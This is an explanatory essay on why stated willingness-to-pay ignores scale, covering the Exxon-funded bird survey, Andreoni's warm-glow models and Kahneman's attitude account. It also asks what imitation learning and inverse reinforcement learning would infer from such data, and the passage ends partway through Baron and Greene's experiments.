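# Warm Glow and Outcome Value in Human Data: What Imitation Learning and Preference Inference Learn from Each

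## Flat answers about large numbers, and two ways of learning from them

When asked what they would pay to save animals or human lives, people often name nearly the same sum whether the number saved is small or very large. In the standard example, a 1991 survey, separate groups of shoppers near Atlanta, Georgia, said what their households would pay each year to stop 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 wild birds from drowning in oil ponds. The averages were $80, $78 and $88. Economists have argued over such answers for decades, mostly because courts and governments wanted to use them to price environmental damage. The answers also matter for machine learning, because a system that learns people's values from what they say and do will encounter many of them, and what it learns from them depends on its learning method.

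### The bird survey

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. A federal appeals court ruled the same year that damages for harm to nature could include nonuse value, the worth people place on a natural resource apart from any use they make of it. Market prices don't measure that worth, so economists survey people about it. Breedlove (1999), in *Natural Resources*, a briefing for the US Congress, describes the usual technique, contingent valuation, as a survey that sets up a hypothetical market. The researcher describes a good and a way of paying for it, often higher prices or taxes, and asks how much people would pay. A person's *willingness to pay* for a given good is the most they say they would give up, or do give up, for it. Someone who would pay $12 to enter a park but not $13 has a willingness to pay of $12.

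Exxon hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to examine the method. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) tested whether people named larger sums for more of a good, which is close to a minimum requirement if the sums measure the good's value.

In May and June 1991 recruiters stopped adults at two shopping malls, one in Atlanta's southern suburbs and one in the more rural town of Gainesville, and 1,205 people filled in the bird questionnaire. The researchers chose the area because it lies well outside the Central Flyway, the migration route from Montana and North Dakota down to Texas and New Mexico, so few people there would have hunted or watched the birds. Respondents read that more than 250,000 ponds of waste oil and water in the southern part of the flyway attract waterfowl, which sink and drown.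 Federal rules, invented for the survey, would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and the oil companies would pass the cost on to consumers. The researchers reminded respondents to think of their income, expenses and other uses for the money, then asked for "the most that your household would agree to pay each year" in higher prices. They avoided the words "willing to pay" because people in the trial runs had found them confusing.

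Each respondent saw one randomly chosen version. The versions differed in the number of birds and in the phrase describing that number as a share of the flyway's 8.5 million waterfowl: "much less than 1%" for 2,000 birds, less than 1% for 20,000, and about 2% for 200,000.

| | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable answers | 288 | 286 | 281 |
| Mean | $80 | $78 | $88 |
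| Median | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Standard deviation | $187 | $132 | $166 |
| Mean divided by number of birds | 4 cents | 0.4 cents | 0.04 cents |

At the first group's rate per bird, the third group would have offered about $8,000 per household. Nobody expected that, and the researchers tested only whether the sums rose at all. Two tests that compare whole distributions found no difference between any pair of groups. The researchers then fitted statistical models that allow for differences between respondents. A linear model gave averages of $59, $59 and $71, differences that could easily be due to chance. A logarithmic model gave $81, $80 and $123, and the highest figure differed significantly from the other two, but only at the 10 percent level. Desvousges and colleagues preferred the linear model because it fitted better, and added that samples at least twice as large might have made its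 differences significant too. The data are therefore compatible with a small rise, but hard to reconcile with one anywhere near the hundredfold increase in the number of birds. *An Investigation of Part-Whole Biases in Contingent-Valuation Studies* (Boyle, Desvousges and colleagues, 1994), the journal version, also reports no statistically significant difference between the groups.

This pattern is called *scope insensitivity*, which means that valuations change little or not at all when the quantity at stake changes a great deal. The answers were not random, though. Respondents who had hunted waterfowl offered more than those who had not, by an estimated $112, $42 and $67 in the linear model for the three versions. Each gap is several times the $10 between the highest and lowest group averages, so the amounts depended much more on who was answering than on how many birds the question mentioned.

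There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The researchers dropped 29 percent of the answers: 206 people gave no number, 95 wrote zero in apparent protest at the exercise, and the rest named sums that were implausible for their income or that distorted the statistics. Other ways of cleaning the data did not change the conclusions. Exxon paid for the work and had an obvious interest in seeing the method fail, although one of the economists, Kevin Boyle, wrote in the 2010 reprint that the company put no pressure on the team. William Desvousges recalled in the same edition that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. Mall shoppers do not represent the American public, but random assignment protects the comparison between the groups, which is the finding that matters here.

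A companion experiment on oil spills had a similar result. One group said how much they would pay for a plan to limit the damage from spills under 50,000 gallons, and another group did the same for a plan that also covered larger spills. The average was $144 for the smaller plan and $95 for the larger one.

### Copying the answers

Suppose a machine now receives all the questionnaires. *Imitation learning* means training a model to reproduce what people say or do in a given situation. Here, the training data are pairs of a question *q* and the answer *a* that somebody gave. The model has a large set of adjustable numbers, θ, and assigns a probability p_θ(*a* | *q*) to every possible answer to a question. Training adjusts θ to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, in practice by maximising the sum of log p_θ(*a* | *q*) over all the pairs.

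A model that fitted the Atlanta data well would produce answers like those of a shopper picked at random from the mall. Given one of the bird questions, it would produce "nothing" about one time in six, $25 or less about half the time, and occasionally $1,000. Language models get most of their initial training this way, with a stretch of human writing as the question and the next word as the answer.

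Imitation learning needs no theory of why people answer as they do. This is a large part of its appeal, since nobody has a complete theory and a model can copy a habit that no one has identified. But nothing in the procedure refers to what a bird is worth. Training rewards matching the recorded answers, which stop at 200,000 birds. If a user asks about two million, the model will still produce a figure, but it will depend on how the fitted pattern happens to extend beyond the data.

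### Working back to the values

*Preference inference* treats the answers as evidence about people's values. The learner assumes that some rule turns those values into behaviour, then looks for the values that would make the observed behaviour most probable.

Economists inferred people's values from their choices long before machine learning did, and the oil-spill experiment contains a good example. Some respondents said yes or no to a price drawn at random from six, instead of naming a sum themselves. For the plan that covered only the smaller spills, 69 percent accepted a price of $10, 57 percent $25, 52 percent $50, 56 percent $100, 33 percent $250 and 30 percent $1,000. If a household says yes whenever the price is below what the plan is worth to it, these shares show how values vary across the population. The median household's value seems to lie between $100 and $250.

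The weak point is the word "whenever". People misread questions and change their minds, and a strict rule under which everyone always picks the better option would treat a single slip as proof of a different set of values. Many methods therefore use a *noisy-choice rule*: people choose better options more often, with a probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value. In symbols,

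P(*a*) = exp(β·V(*a*)) / Σ exp(β·V(*b*)),

where V(*a*) is the value of option *a* and the sum runs over all the options *b* on offer. The number β sets how reliable the chooser is. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches the strict one. Take a household to which a plan is worth $80, and let β be 0.05 per dollar. It would accept a price of $50 about 82 percent of the time, a price of $80 half the time, and a price of $110 about 18 percent of the time. For yes-or-no questions economists know this as the logit model. Desvousges and colleagues used a near relative, the probit model, in which the noise follows a bell curve.

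Across both spill plans, 34 percent of people said yes to $1,000 a year, the highest price offered, while only 3 percent of those asked to name their own figure went that high. An average value estimated from the yes-or-no answers therefore depends heavily on the curve the analyst assumes for that last third of respondents and on where the curve ends. The researchers concluded that, in the most extreme case, two analysts using the same data and standard techniques could produce estimates several orders of magnitude apart. A value that a learner infers this way depends on its theory of how people choose, and the data may do little to correct a wrong theory.

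Most behaviour is a sequence of actions in a changing situation rather than a single answer on a form. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is preference inference for such sequences. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell and describe the task as finding an agent's unknown reward function from its behaviour. The idea depends on three terms, which the example of a donor can illustrate.

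A *state* is the agent's situation, such as 20,000 birds at risk this year and $500 in the bank. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state. Sending $50 for netting, for example, leaves fewer birds at risk and $450 in the bank. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to states, or to states and actions, and the agent is assumed to maximise that number over time. One possible reward function adds one point for every bird alive at the end of the year and subtracts two for every dollar spent.

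The learner is given the states and actions and has to recover the rule. It must also account for later rewards, because an action that brings no reward itself may still be worth taking for what follows. A driver brakes before a bend to stay on the road, and a learner that considered only the moment of braking might infer that the driver liked going slowly. Amin and Singh assume that the agent always acts optimally. Other versions replace that assumption with the noisy-choice rule and let V stand for all the reward the agent can expect from an action onwards.

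Much of the earlier work on learning from several environments, they note, ultimately aimed only to mimic or predict behaviour. They want to learn the reward function itself, partly because people can interpret it and partly because a learner can use it in new settings. In one of their examples, a psychologist watches a mouse in one maze after another. A record of the mouse's turns in the first maze is of little use in the second, but someone who has worked out that the mouse wants the cheese can make a fair guess at its route. A reward function for the Atlanta shoppers could similarly be applied to a question about two million birds.

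A learner that infers a reward function would also have to specify whether the reward comes from the birds' survival, from the act of paying for it, or from both. A household that sends $80 may be motivated by any of these, and an imitator can leave open which one it is.

Would a model trained on answers like those from Atlanta learn to ignore scale when valuing outcomes, treating the deaths of 200,000 birds as hardly worse than the deaths of 2,000? And if the shoppers were paying at least partly for the satisfaction of helping, which economists call warm glow, could a learner find that out from what they said and did?

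## Valuing the outcome and valuing one's own act

*Outcome value* is the value someone places on a state of the world, such as the birds in the oil ponds surviving, whoever brings it about. A person who wants to have helped the birds is motivated by *warm glow*, the private benefit they get from their own act of giving or helping, apart from its result. The economist James Andreoni put both motives into one model in papers published in 1989 and 1990. A learner can tell the motives apart only where they lead to different behaviour, and the model shows where that happens.

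### Andreoni's models

Suppose a person has an income *w*, keeps *x* for their own consumption and gives *g* to a cause. Everyone else, including the government, gives *H* in total, so the cause receives *G* = *g* + *H*. Economists describe what the person wants with a utility function *U*, which works like a reward function for a single choice. What enters the function depends on the kind of giver:

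- A *pure altruist* has utility U(*x*, *G*) and cares only about own consumption and the total good provided.
- An *impure altruist* has utility U(*x*, *G*, *g*) and gets warm glow from the gift as well.
- A *pure warm-glow giver* has utility U(*x*, *g*) and does not care about the total at all.

EconPort's online handbook entry *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow* notes that an impure altruist's gift counts twice, once as part of the total and once as the giver's own. Terminology varies. *The Price of Warm Glow* (Lilley and Slonim, 2013) uses "impure altruist" for someone who gives only for the glow and "mixed altruist" for someone with both motives.

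A dollar given is a dollar not spent, so *x* = *w* − *g*. Since *g* = *G* − *H*, the pure altruist in effect chooses the *G* that maximises

U(*w* + *H* − *G*, *G*).

Income and other people's gifts appear here only as the sum *w* + *H*. If the government takes $10 from this person and gives it to the cause, *w* falls by 10, *H* rises by 10 and the sum stays the same. The best *G* therefore stays the same too, and the person reaches it by giving $10 less. Economists call the two kinds of gift perfect substitutes, because a dollar from anybody serves the pure altruist equally well. For the impure altruist the expression becomes

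U(*w* + *H* − *G*, *G*, *G* − *H*),

where *H* also stands on its own in the last place. The tax now makes a difference, because a dollar that the government takes and passes on is not a gift from the taxpayer.

A numerical example shows how large the difference can be. In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) write the impure altruist's utility as a weighted sum of the logarithms of *x*, *G* and *g*. The table uses invented weights, chosen so that three people, each with an income of $100, all give $30 when others give $40.

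| | Utility | Others give $40 | A $10 tax goes to the cause | Others give $4,000, no tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruist | 0.5 ln *x* + 0.5 ln *G* | $30 | $20 | $0 |
| Impure altruist | 0.6 ln *x* + 0.25 ln *G* + 0.15 ln *g* | $30 | $25 | $20 |
| Pure warm-glow giver | 0.7 ln *x* + 0.3 ln *g* | $30 | $27 | $30 |

A learner that saw only the first gift of $30 could not tell these people apart. After the tax, the pure altruist gives $10 less and the cause still receives $70. The pure warm-glow giver gives $3 less, only because they have less money to spend. *Crowd-out* is the fall in a person's own gift when others, or a tax on that person, supply more of the same good. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, concluded that crowd-out should be incomplete if people care whether a gift is their own or comes from others or the government.

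The last column helps explain why economists wanted warm glow in the model. When a cause already has $4,000, the pure altruist in the example gives nothing, because another dollar would add too little to be worth the sacrifice. Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, had already derived the dollar-for-dollar response to public funding. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, call several of the pure model's conclusions absurd, including that only a very small share of the population should contribute to a charity. In fact, most households give every year, and Americans on average give nearly 2 percent of their income.

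The impure altruist gives $20 to the same large cause, almost entirely for the glow, although the total has more weight in this person's utility (0.25) than the gift does (0.15). As Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues explain, the value of adding to the total falls as the total grows, so warm glow increasingly determines whether the person gives another dollar. The person cares about the outcome, but others have already given so much that a small gift would barely improve it. A learner that inferred indifference to the outcome from the $20 would therefore be mistaken.

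### Motives that resemble warm glow

Konow (2006), in *Mixed Feelings*, defines warm glow as a good feeling from giving. In Andreoni's equations, though, the separate *g* can stand for anything that makes people treat their own gifts differently from other people's. Andreoni and Payne admit that the notion is something of a black box, which could contain sympathy, guilt, obedience to a norm or the wish for approval. *Altruism and Egoism/Warm Glow in Economics and Psychology* lists six specific types. The broad category may be enough to predict the effect of a tax, but a learner that has to predict what people will do in a new situation needs to distinguish the motives within it, because they respond to different things.

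Outcome value that levels off as numbers grow can be mistaken for warm glow. Someone may care a great deal about the first few thousand birds saved and much less about later thousands. That person might offer $80 to save 2,000 birds and $85 to save 200,000, but so might someone paying mostly for the satisfaction of helping. Now suppose a foundation withdraws a dollar of its own for every dollar the household puts towards netting, so that the number of birds saved no longer depends on the household. Anyone who cares only about the birds has no reason to pay, however quickly their concern levels off, while someone who values the act of giving still has one. Andreoni and Payne describe a laboratory version of this case, in which more than half of the participants gave anyway.

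A duty to give one's fair share can look much like enjoyment of giving, because the share need not depend on how many birds the money saves. The two motives differ when someone else would have helped anyway. If the oil companies' owners agree to pay the whole cost of the netting, households have no share left to pay. A person moved by fairness can then stop with a clear conscience, while a person who enjoys giving has lost an opportunity and may look for another cause.

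A sense of duty can also lead someone to give without regard to the outcome. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues mention someone who feels guilty unless they give away a certain percentage of their income, and count this person as a pure warm-glow giver because the size of the gift does not depend on what the recipient gets. *Motives to give in economics and psychology* (Ottoni-Wilhelm and Vesterlund, 2023) examines how economists' warm glow relates to what psychologists call a moral principle of care. The amounts given by someone who always donates a fixed percentage may never distinguish guilt from pleasure, but their willingness to be asked might. In the dictator game, an experiment in which one person decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger, some people share when they have to play but leave if they can. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc,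 2022) reports that some even paid a dollar to avoid the situation, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected sharing to feel good.

The wish for approval is easier to separate out. Harbaugh (1998) contrasts models in which donors benefit from the act of giving itself with one in which they give because it brings them others' approval. If a gift is secret and will stay secret, approval can't be the reason for it. The giver may still think better of themselves afterwards, but that benefit comes from their own act and needs no audience, so it belongs with warm glow.

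Distress at a victim's suffering can also prompt a gift. A person who comes across a duck struggling in oil may pay for its rescue mainly to stop feeling upset. If a warden arrives first and cleans the bird, the distress ends and so does the reason to pay. Walking away might also end the distress, but it would not satisfy someone who valued the duck's survival. The warden's rescue would not satisfy a person seeking warm glow, because they wanted to rescue the duck themselves.

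Combining the cases rules out more explanations than any single case does. Someone who gives secretly, knowing that an equal cut in funding elsewhere will cancel out the gift, is not giving to win approval or improve the outcome. Warm glow remains a likely explanation, as does a personal rule about how much to give.

Asking people why they give may not reveal whether they value the outcome or the warm glow of giving. In *The Valmont effect*, Elster (2011) argues that people who give for the glow must believe they are acting purely for the sake of others, since otherwise they would not feel it. If he is right, these donors deceive themselves and would sincerely say that they gave to help others. A model trained on donors' explanations would then learn to talk about outcomes even when the glow motivated the gift.

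### Glow from the deed and glow from the difference it makes

The fact that people pay for warm glow implies that they will pay the same amount however many birds are saved, but only if the glow attaches to the gift or the deed. In Andreoni's function, the glow comes from *g*, the dollars given, and the number of birds each dollar saves does not appear. Lilley and Slonim make the assumption explicit by attaching the glow to the giver's sacrifice. When a third party matches a donation, the charity receives more, but the giver sacrifices no more and so gets no extra glow.

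This kind of warm glow can make help inefficient as well as insensitive to scale. A consultant who could earn $100 in an hour might instead spend it folding letters for a charity, which values the work at $15. A pure altruist would work the hour for pay, give the charity $15 and keep $85. In Lilley and Slonim's terms, at least 85 percent of the consultant's sacrifice was for the experience of volunteering.

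The glow may instead come from the difference givers believe they made. *A theory of impact philanthropy* (Duncan, 2004) describes a donor who wants to make a difference personally, and who can therefore get less satisfaction when others also contribute. Such a donor can feel much better about saving 20,000 birds than about saving 2,000.

Take a household that would pay at most $80 for a plan that saves 2,000 birds, and offer it a plan that saves ten times as many. If it is paying for glow from the deed, it will still pay $80. If it is paying for glow from its impact, and believes that its payment saves all the birds in the plan, the answer depends on how satisfaction grows with the number:

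- In proportion to the number of birds: $800, provided the household can afford it.
- In proportion to the square root of the number: about $253.
- In proportion to the logarithm of the number: about $104.

The household would give the same three figures if it valued the birds themselves and that value grew in the same three ways. So an answer that rises with the number of birds does not rule out warm glow. An answer that barely rises may come from glow over the deed, from glow over impact that levels off, or from outcome value that levels off. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch proposed that answers are flat because people are buying moral satisfaction, but this explanation works only if that satisfaction barely rises with the number helped.

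To separate glow over impact from outcome value, a learner needs choices in which it matters who helps. In *Impure Impact Giving*, Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2018) represent the distinction by adding the donor's own impact to λ times the output that others provide. When λ = 1, a result counts equally whoever produces it, as outcome value requires, and when λ = 0, only the donor's own impact counts.

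Suppose a donor can let a rival save 20,000 birds, or keep the rival out and personally save 15,000 at trivial cost. With λ = 1, the donor lets the rival act. With λ = 0.5, the rival's 20,000 birds count as 10,000, so the donor prefers to save the 15,000, although 5,000 more birds die. Asking this donor about increasing numbers of birds would never reveal this discounting, since their answers could rise with the number just as a pure altruist's would.

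This kind of glow depends on the difference people believe they make, which may not be the number in the question. Every household in the Atlanta survey would have paid through higher prices, so it is unclear how many birds any one household could take credit for. A household that credited itself with a fixed share of the result would have felt responsible for ten times as many birds when the plan saved ten times as many, but one that pictured the same handful of birds each time would have had no reason to offer more. Belief also determines how the equal cut that cancels a gift affects the donor's glow. The donor feels the glow from impact until they learn of the cut, but keeps the glow from the deed even afterward.

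A problem can also grow without changing what a gift achieves. If $50 pays for a net over one pond, it does so whether the region has a hundred ponds or a thousand. A donor who gives $50 in both cases isn't ignoring the gift's effect, and even a pure altruist might reasonably do this. A test of whether people respond to scale has to change the number helped by the payment, and respondents have to notice and believe the change.

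Letting people choose the size of their gift complicates matters further, as Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm illustrate with matched donations. If someone promises to add a dollar to every dollar given, and a donor writes the same cheque as before, there are two possible explanations. The donor may care only about the cheque, so that the match changed nothing. Or the donor may care about what the charity receives, and chose to buy twice as much because the match halved the price of each dollar received.

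The ambiguity remains when each dollar has ten times the effect. If the donor's glow is proportional to the logarithm of impact, the tenfold increase only adds a constant to it, because ln(10*g*) = ln 10 + ln *g*, where *g* is the size of the gift. The best gift therefore stays the same even for a donor whose glow comes entirely from impact. A choice between two charities that differ only in that one saves ten times as many birds per dollar would be more informative. A donor whose glow comes only from the size of the gift has no reason to prefer either charity, while a donor whose glow comes from impact will choose the more effective one.

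Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm derive another test by comparing a match with a tax rebate. With a 50 percent rebate, a $100 cheque costs the donor $50, which halves the price of both the donor's own gift and the amount the charity receives. With a one-for-one match, the donor can also get $100 to the charity for $50, but writes a cheque for only $50. People who care only about what the charity receives should respond identically to the two schemes. People who also get a warm glow from their own cheque will generally respond differently, so a learner with data on both schemes has evidence that the match alone can't provide.

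The evidence suggests that at least some warm glow depends on what a gift achieves. Andreoni and Payne cite experiments by James Konow in which gifts to needier recipients produced warmer feelings, and they conclude that the glow depends critically on the context, the need and the impact of the donation. Carpenter (2021), in *The shape of warm glow*, estimated the glow from a lottery fundraiser. Among participants who named warm glow as their main motive, it rose with the size of the donation, but each further dollar added less. Because this finding concerns only the amount given, it fits both glow from the act and glow from the difference made. Konow's result is harder to explain if donors respond only to what they give up, but a response to one recipient's need does not show that the glow would grow noticeably, let alone tenfold, with ten times as many recipients.

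## Three readings of answers that ignore scale

People who offer about $80 whether a plan saves 2,000 birds or 200,000 may be paying for the satisfaction of helping. Two other explanations have at least as much support. On the *attitude reading*, the stated sum expresses how strongly a person feels about an issue rather than a price for a quantity. On the *survey-artifact reading*, answers ignore scale because of how researchers designed the question, or how respondents understood it and whether they believed it. All three may hold for the same survey, but they predict different answers when one feature of the question changes, and researchers have changed many of these features.

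### Moral satisfaction

The warm-glow reading of these surveys goes back to *Valuing public goods* (Kahneman and Knetsch, 1992), which reported a telephone survey of residents of greater Vancouver. One group said what they would pay for a broad package of environmental services, including wilderness, wildlife, parks, disaster preparedness and industrial waste disposal. They then said how much of that sum should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of that share should go to rescue equipment and personnel. A second group started with disaster preparedness, and a third valued only the rescue equipment and personnel. The table gives the mean answers, with medians in brackets, as *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) reproduces them.

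| | Started from the whole package (66 people) | Started from disaster preparedness (78 people) | Rescue only (74 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 ($50) | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 ($10) | $152 ($50) | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 ($1) | $75 ($16) | $123 ($25) |

The three groups' first answers averaged $136, $152 and $123, although each good was meant to include the next. In the bottom row, people who considered the rescue equipment alone valued it at $123, while those who reached it by dividing up a larger sum valued it at $14. Economists call both patterns *embedding effects*.

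Kahneman and Knetsch proposed that people were buying moral satisfaction. To test this, they also asked how much satisfaction people would expect from contributing to various causes. The causes with high satisfaction ratings tended to attract the largest sums.

Nickerson (1995), in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?*, objected that this comparison used averages for each cause, while the hypothesis is about what happens within each person. A pattern in the averages may not hold for most individuals. For example, suppose three people rate two causes for satisfaction from 0 to 4. One gives cause A a 4 and cause B a 0, and offers $100 for A and nothing for B. The other two each give A a 1 and B a 2, but offer $10 for A and $5 for B. On average, A gets both the higher rating and the larger sum, but two of the three people would pay more for the cause that satisfies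 them less.

Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, replied that such surveys are about averages anyway, so averages are the right thing to compare. That is a fair answer if the aim is to rank causes, but not if it is to learn why someone pays. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, also considered whether a few unusual people with widely varying answers could have produced similar correlations in their own later data, and were satisfied that this had not happened. Nickerson's objection to the 1992 comparison still holds, but it shows a gap in the evidence without disproving the hypothesis.

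A more damaging argument comes from Andreoni's model, the theory that Kahneman and Knetsch cited. Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, points out that most givers in the model also care about the good itself. Part of such an impure altruist's offer reflects outcome value, and that part should grow with the quantity of the good even if the glow does not. Answers would be flat only if a large share of respondents cared about little except the glow.

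The bird survey shows how extreme the mixture would have to be. If each household's offer is a fixed glow plus a value proportional to the number of birds, offers of $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000 imply a glow of $79.92 and a value of 8 cents for the 2,000 birds. The outcome value could be larger if it levelled off as the number of birds grew, but then the levelling-off would explain much of the insensitivity to scale that the warm-glow reading attributes to the glow.

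Bishop thinks many critics of these surveys had a different explanation in mind, which he calls the good feelings hypothesis. Because nobody collects the money, a respondent can enjoy feeling generous at no cost. He finds this hard to reconcile with the Vancouver answers. If good feelings were free, the first group could have named a large sum again for disaster preparedness, but they stopped at $29. Perhaps the first answer had already satisfied them, but the hypothesis has no rule for when that happens.

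He also describes experiments in which people bought ordinary goods rather than supporting a good cause. The economists Jeremy Clark and Lana Friesen sold people bundles of orange juice, pens and a disposable camera for real money, and an item's value still depended on whether it was offered alone or as part of a larger bundle. When the bundles went to charity instead, the inconsistency did not appear, though one would expect the reverse if moral satisfaction caused it. These results are relevant to the bottom row of the Vancouver table, but they don't explain why separate groups give similar sums for small and large goods.

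The best evidence for warm glow comes from researchers who tried to measure it and remove its effect. In *Warm Glow and Embedding in Contingent Valuation*, Nunes and Schokkaert (2001) gave survey respondents a list of attitude statements. They scored each person's warm-glow motivation using factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. The sums people stated failed the test for sensitivity to scale, but passed after the researchers removed the effect of warm-glow motivation. They call the adjusted sums "dry", or "cold" in the journal version, *Identifying the warm glow effect in contingent valuation*.

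The dry sums also passed an *adding-up test*, which requires that what a person would pay for two goods together equal what they would pay for one plus what they would then pay for the other. A fixed amount of glow breaks this rule. Someone who values each of two nature reserves at $10, and gets $30 of glow from any payment, would offer $40 for one reserve, $40 for the other once the first was safe, and $50 for both. Subtracting the glow from each answer leaves $10, $10 and $20, which add up.

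Nunes and Schokkaert give good grounds for thinking that warm glow raises the sums people state, but weaker grounds for thinking that it makes those sums insensitive to scale. If people are randomly assigned to see the small good or the large one, both groups should contain about equally many people who seek warm glow. Subtracting each person's glow then leaves the expected gap between the groups unchanged and mainly reduces the spread of answers within each group. This could reveal a real but modest response to scale that noise had hidden in the raw data. The attitude statements may also have measured general concern for the issue along with pleasure in giving.

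If warm glow does make answers flat, people who only rate how important a problem is, without giving anything, should follow the numbers more closely, because they have no gift to feel good about. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, derives this prediction and reports that it failed, because ratings of importance ignored quantity too.

### A feeling on a dollar scale

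The ratings come from a study that asked people to judge several things, including the satisfaction of giving. In the summer of 1991, Kahneman and Ritov recruited 1,441 visitors to the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, and showed them short headlines about public problems, most with a one-sentence remedy. In a typical example, pollution was making reptiles on the Mexican coast infertile, and the remedy was hormone treatment. The study covered 37 issues, from lead paint to Spanish moss.

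Each visitor answered only one kind of question. Some said how much they would voluntarily contribute through their tax form. Others rated their support for government action, the satisfaction they would expect from contributing, or the importance of the problem. For each kind of question, the researchers ranked the issues by their average answer. They then compared the rankings using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

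| | Dollars | Support | Importance | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 0.87 | | | |
| Support | 0.84 | 0.85 | | |
| Importance | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.88 | |
| Satisfaction | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The figures on the diagonal show how closely each ranking matched itself when the researchers repeatedly resampled their data. The ranking by dollars matched the ranking by political support almost as closely as it matched itself. Expected satisfaction had no special link to the dollar amounts, since political support predicted them equally well. The remedy also seemed to matter little. People who rated importance saw only the problem, yet their ranking came close to the ranking by dollars offered for a solution.

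Kahneman and Ritov concluded that all four questions measure one underlying attitude. Kahneman and colleagues wrote this as X = A + S + e, where X is a response, A is a shared feeling about the issue, S is a component specific to the kind of question, and e is random error. In this model, differences in A account for most of the differences between issues.

An economist can object that a good measure of value would also produce these correlations. People should pay more for things that matter more and call those things important, so high correlations alone can't show whether people are stating a price or expressing a feeling.

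Part of the reply is that the same pattern appears when nobody is buying anything. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 899 adults eligible for jury service read about companies that had injured their customers. Some set punitive damages in dollars, some rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and some rated how severely it deserved to be punished. Across 28 cases, the ranking by dollars correlated 0.80 with the ranking by outrage and 0.92 with the ranking by deserved punishment. Jurors don't acquire a good or make a gift, so neither outcome value in the economist's sense nor the warm glow of giving can explain why the dollar awards so closely resembled the museum visitors' offers.

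Kahneman and colleagues think that someone who reads about birds in oil ponds pictures a typical case, perhaps one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and answers according to the feeling this picture arouses. Reading about a hundred times as many birds brings the same picture to mind, so the answer hardly changes unless something draws attention to the number.

On one reading, ignoring scale is a general habit of judgment. People who watch an unpleasant film or hold a hand in cold water later judge the episode by a representative moment and give little weight to how long it lasted. Adding a period of milder pain at the end can even make them remember the episode as less unpleasant, even though it increases the total pain.

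If people value a cause by picturing a typical member, they may pay more for a part than for the whole that contains it. Kahneman and Ritov tested this with different groups of museum visitors. On average, visitors would pay $12.80 to address a rise in multiple myeloma, a cancer, but $17.35 if the rise was among the young and $8.55 if it was among the elderly. They would pay $3.48 to protect threatened reptiles, but $4.97 for turtles and $2.27 for lizards. Someone who valued outcomes consistently would not pay more to protect turtles than to protect all reptiles, including turtles. The warm-glow and poor-wording readings could be adjusted to fit this result afterward, but only the attitude reading predicts that people will pay more for the part with the most moving typical member than for the whole.

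When the size of a problem is easy to see, people do respond to it, but Kahneman and colleagues found that they add its effect to their feeling about the cause instead of multiplying the two. Their respondents divided $40 between a general environmental fund and a named species whose population had fallen by a stated percentage. Suppose, with invented figures, that people give an obscure species $8 after a mild decline and $12 after a severe one, and give dolphins $16 after a mild decline. For a severe decline, multiplying would raise the dolphins' amount by half as well, to $24, while adding would raise it by the same $4, to $20. The actual answers fitted the additive pattern almost perfectly.

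People's direct choices can also contradict the amounts they offer. When asked to choose between medical check-ups for farm workers at risk of skin cancer and a fund for endangered Australian mammals, 72 people chose the check-ups and 31 chose the mammals. Among people who said how much they would give to each separately, 33 offered more for the check-ups, 36 offered more for the mammals and 43 offered the same. Kahneman and colleagues argue that when people judge one option on its own (*separate evaluation*), they compare an animal with other animals and an illness with other illnesses. On this account, the belief that human health matters more than wildlife affects their judgment only when they consider the options side by side (*joint evaluation*).

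The obvious weakness is that museum visitors gave sums for nine or more headlines in 10 to 15 minutes, while a professional survey may spend a whole interview on one plan. Kahneman and Ritov accepted that their findings might not carry over to professional surveys, and argued only that defenders of those surveys should have to show that the findings don't apply. Some evidence suggests that the findings do carry over. John Payne and colleagues later gave 190 people five surveys of realistic length, on topics such as wolves, salmon and oil spills, in two sessions two weeks apart. Kahneman and colleagues report that the correlations between dollar sums and ratings in these surveys ranged from 0.67 to 1.00.

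### Experiments that separate the explanations

In *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, Baron and Greene (1996) ran 11 experiments to find out which explanation still holds when the others are controlled for. According to Baron, several of the experiments changed one feature of the question that is crucial to a particular explanation.

Perhaps people treat the question as a request for a donation, and a given donation would do the same amount of good however large the problem was. To test this, Baron and Greene told respondents that the size of the good was fixed, and that the government would provide it if more than half of them were willing to pay at least their share of the cost. Under that rule, people could only be stating what the good was worth to them, but they became no more sensitive to quantity.

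People may ignore scale because they have a mental budget for good causes and soon reach its limit. That budget shouldn't limit how much compensation they would accept for losing the good, since they would be receiving money, but those answers also rose too little with scale.

The experiment that bears most directly on warm glow asked respondents how much they would pay, *for each death prevented* per million drivers, for a device that prevents fatal road accidents. The device would prevent either one death or ten, and the price per death did not depend on which. If respondents were buying a fixed amount of warm glow, the price per death should have been lower for ten. Someone who wants $50 worth of glow should offer $50 for a device that prevents one death, but only $5 per death for a device that prevents ten, because ten deaths at $5 each already total $50.

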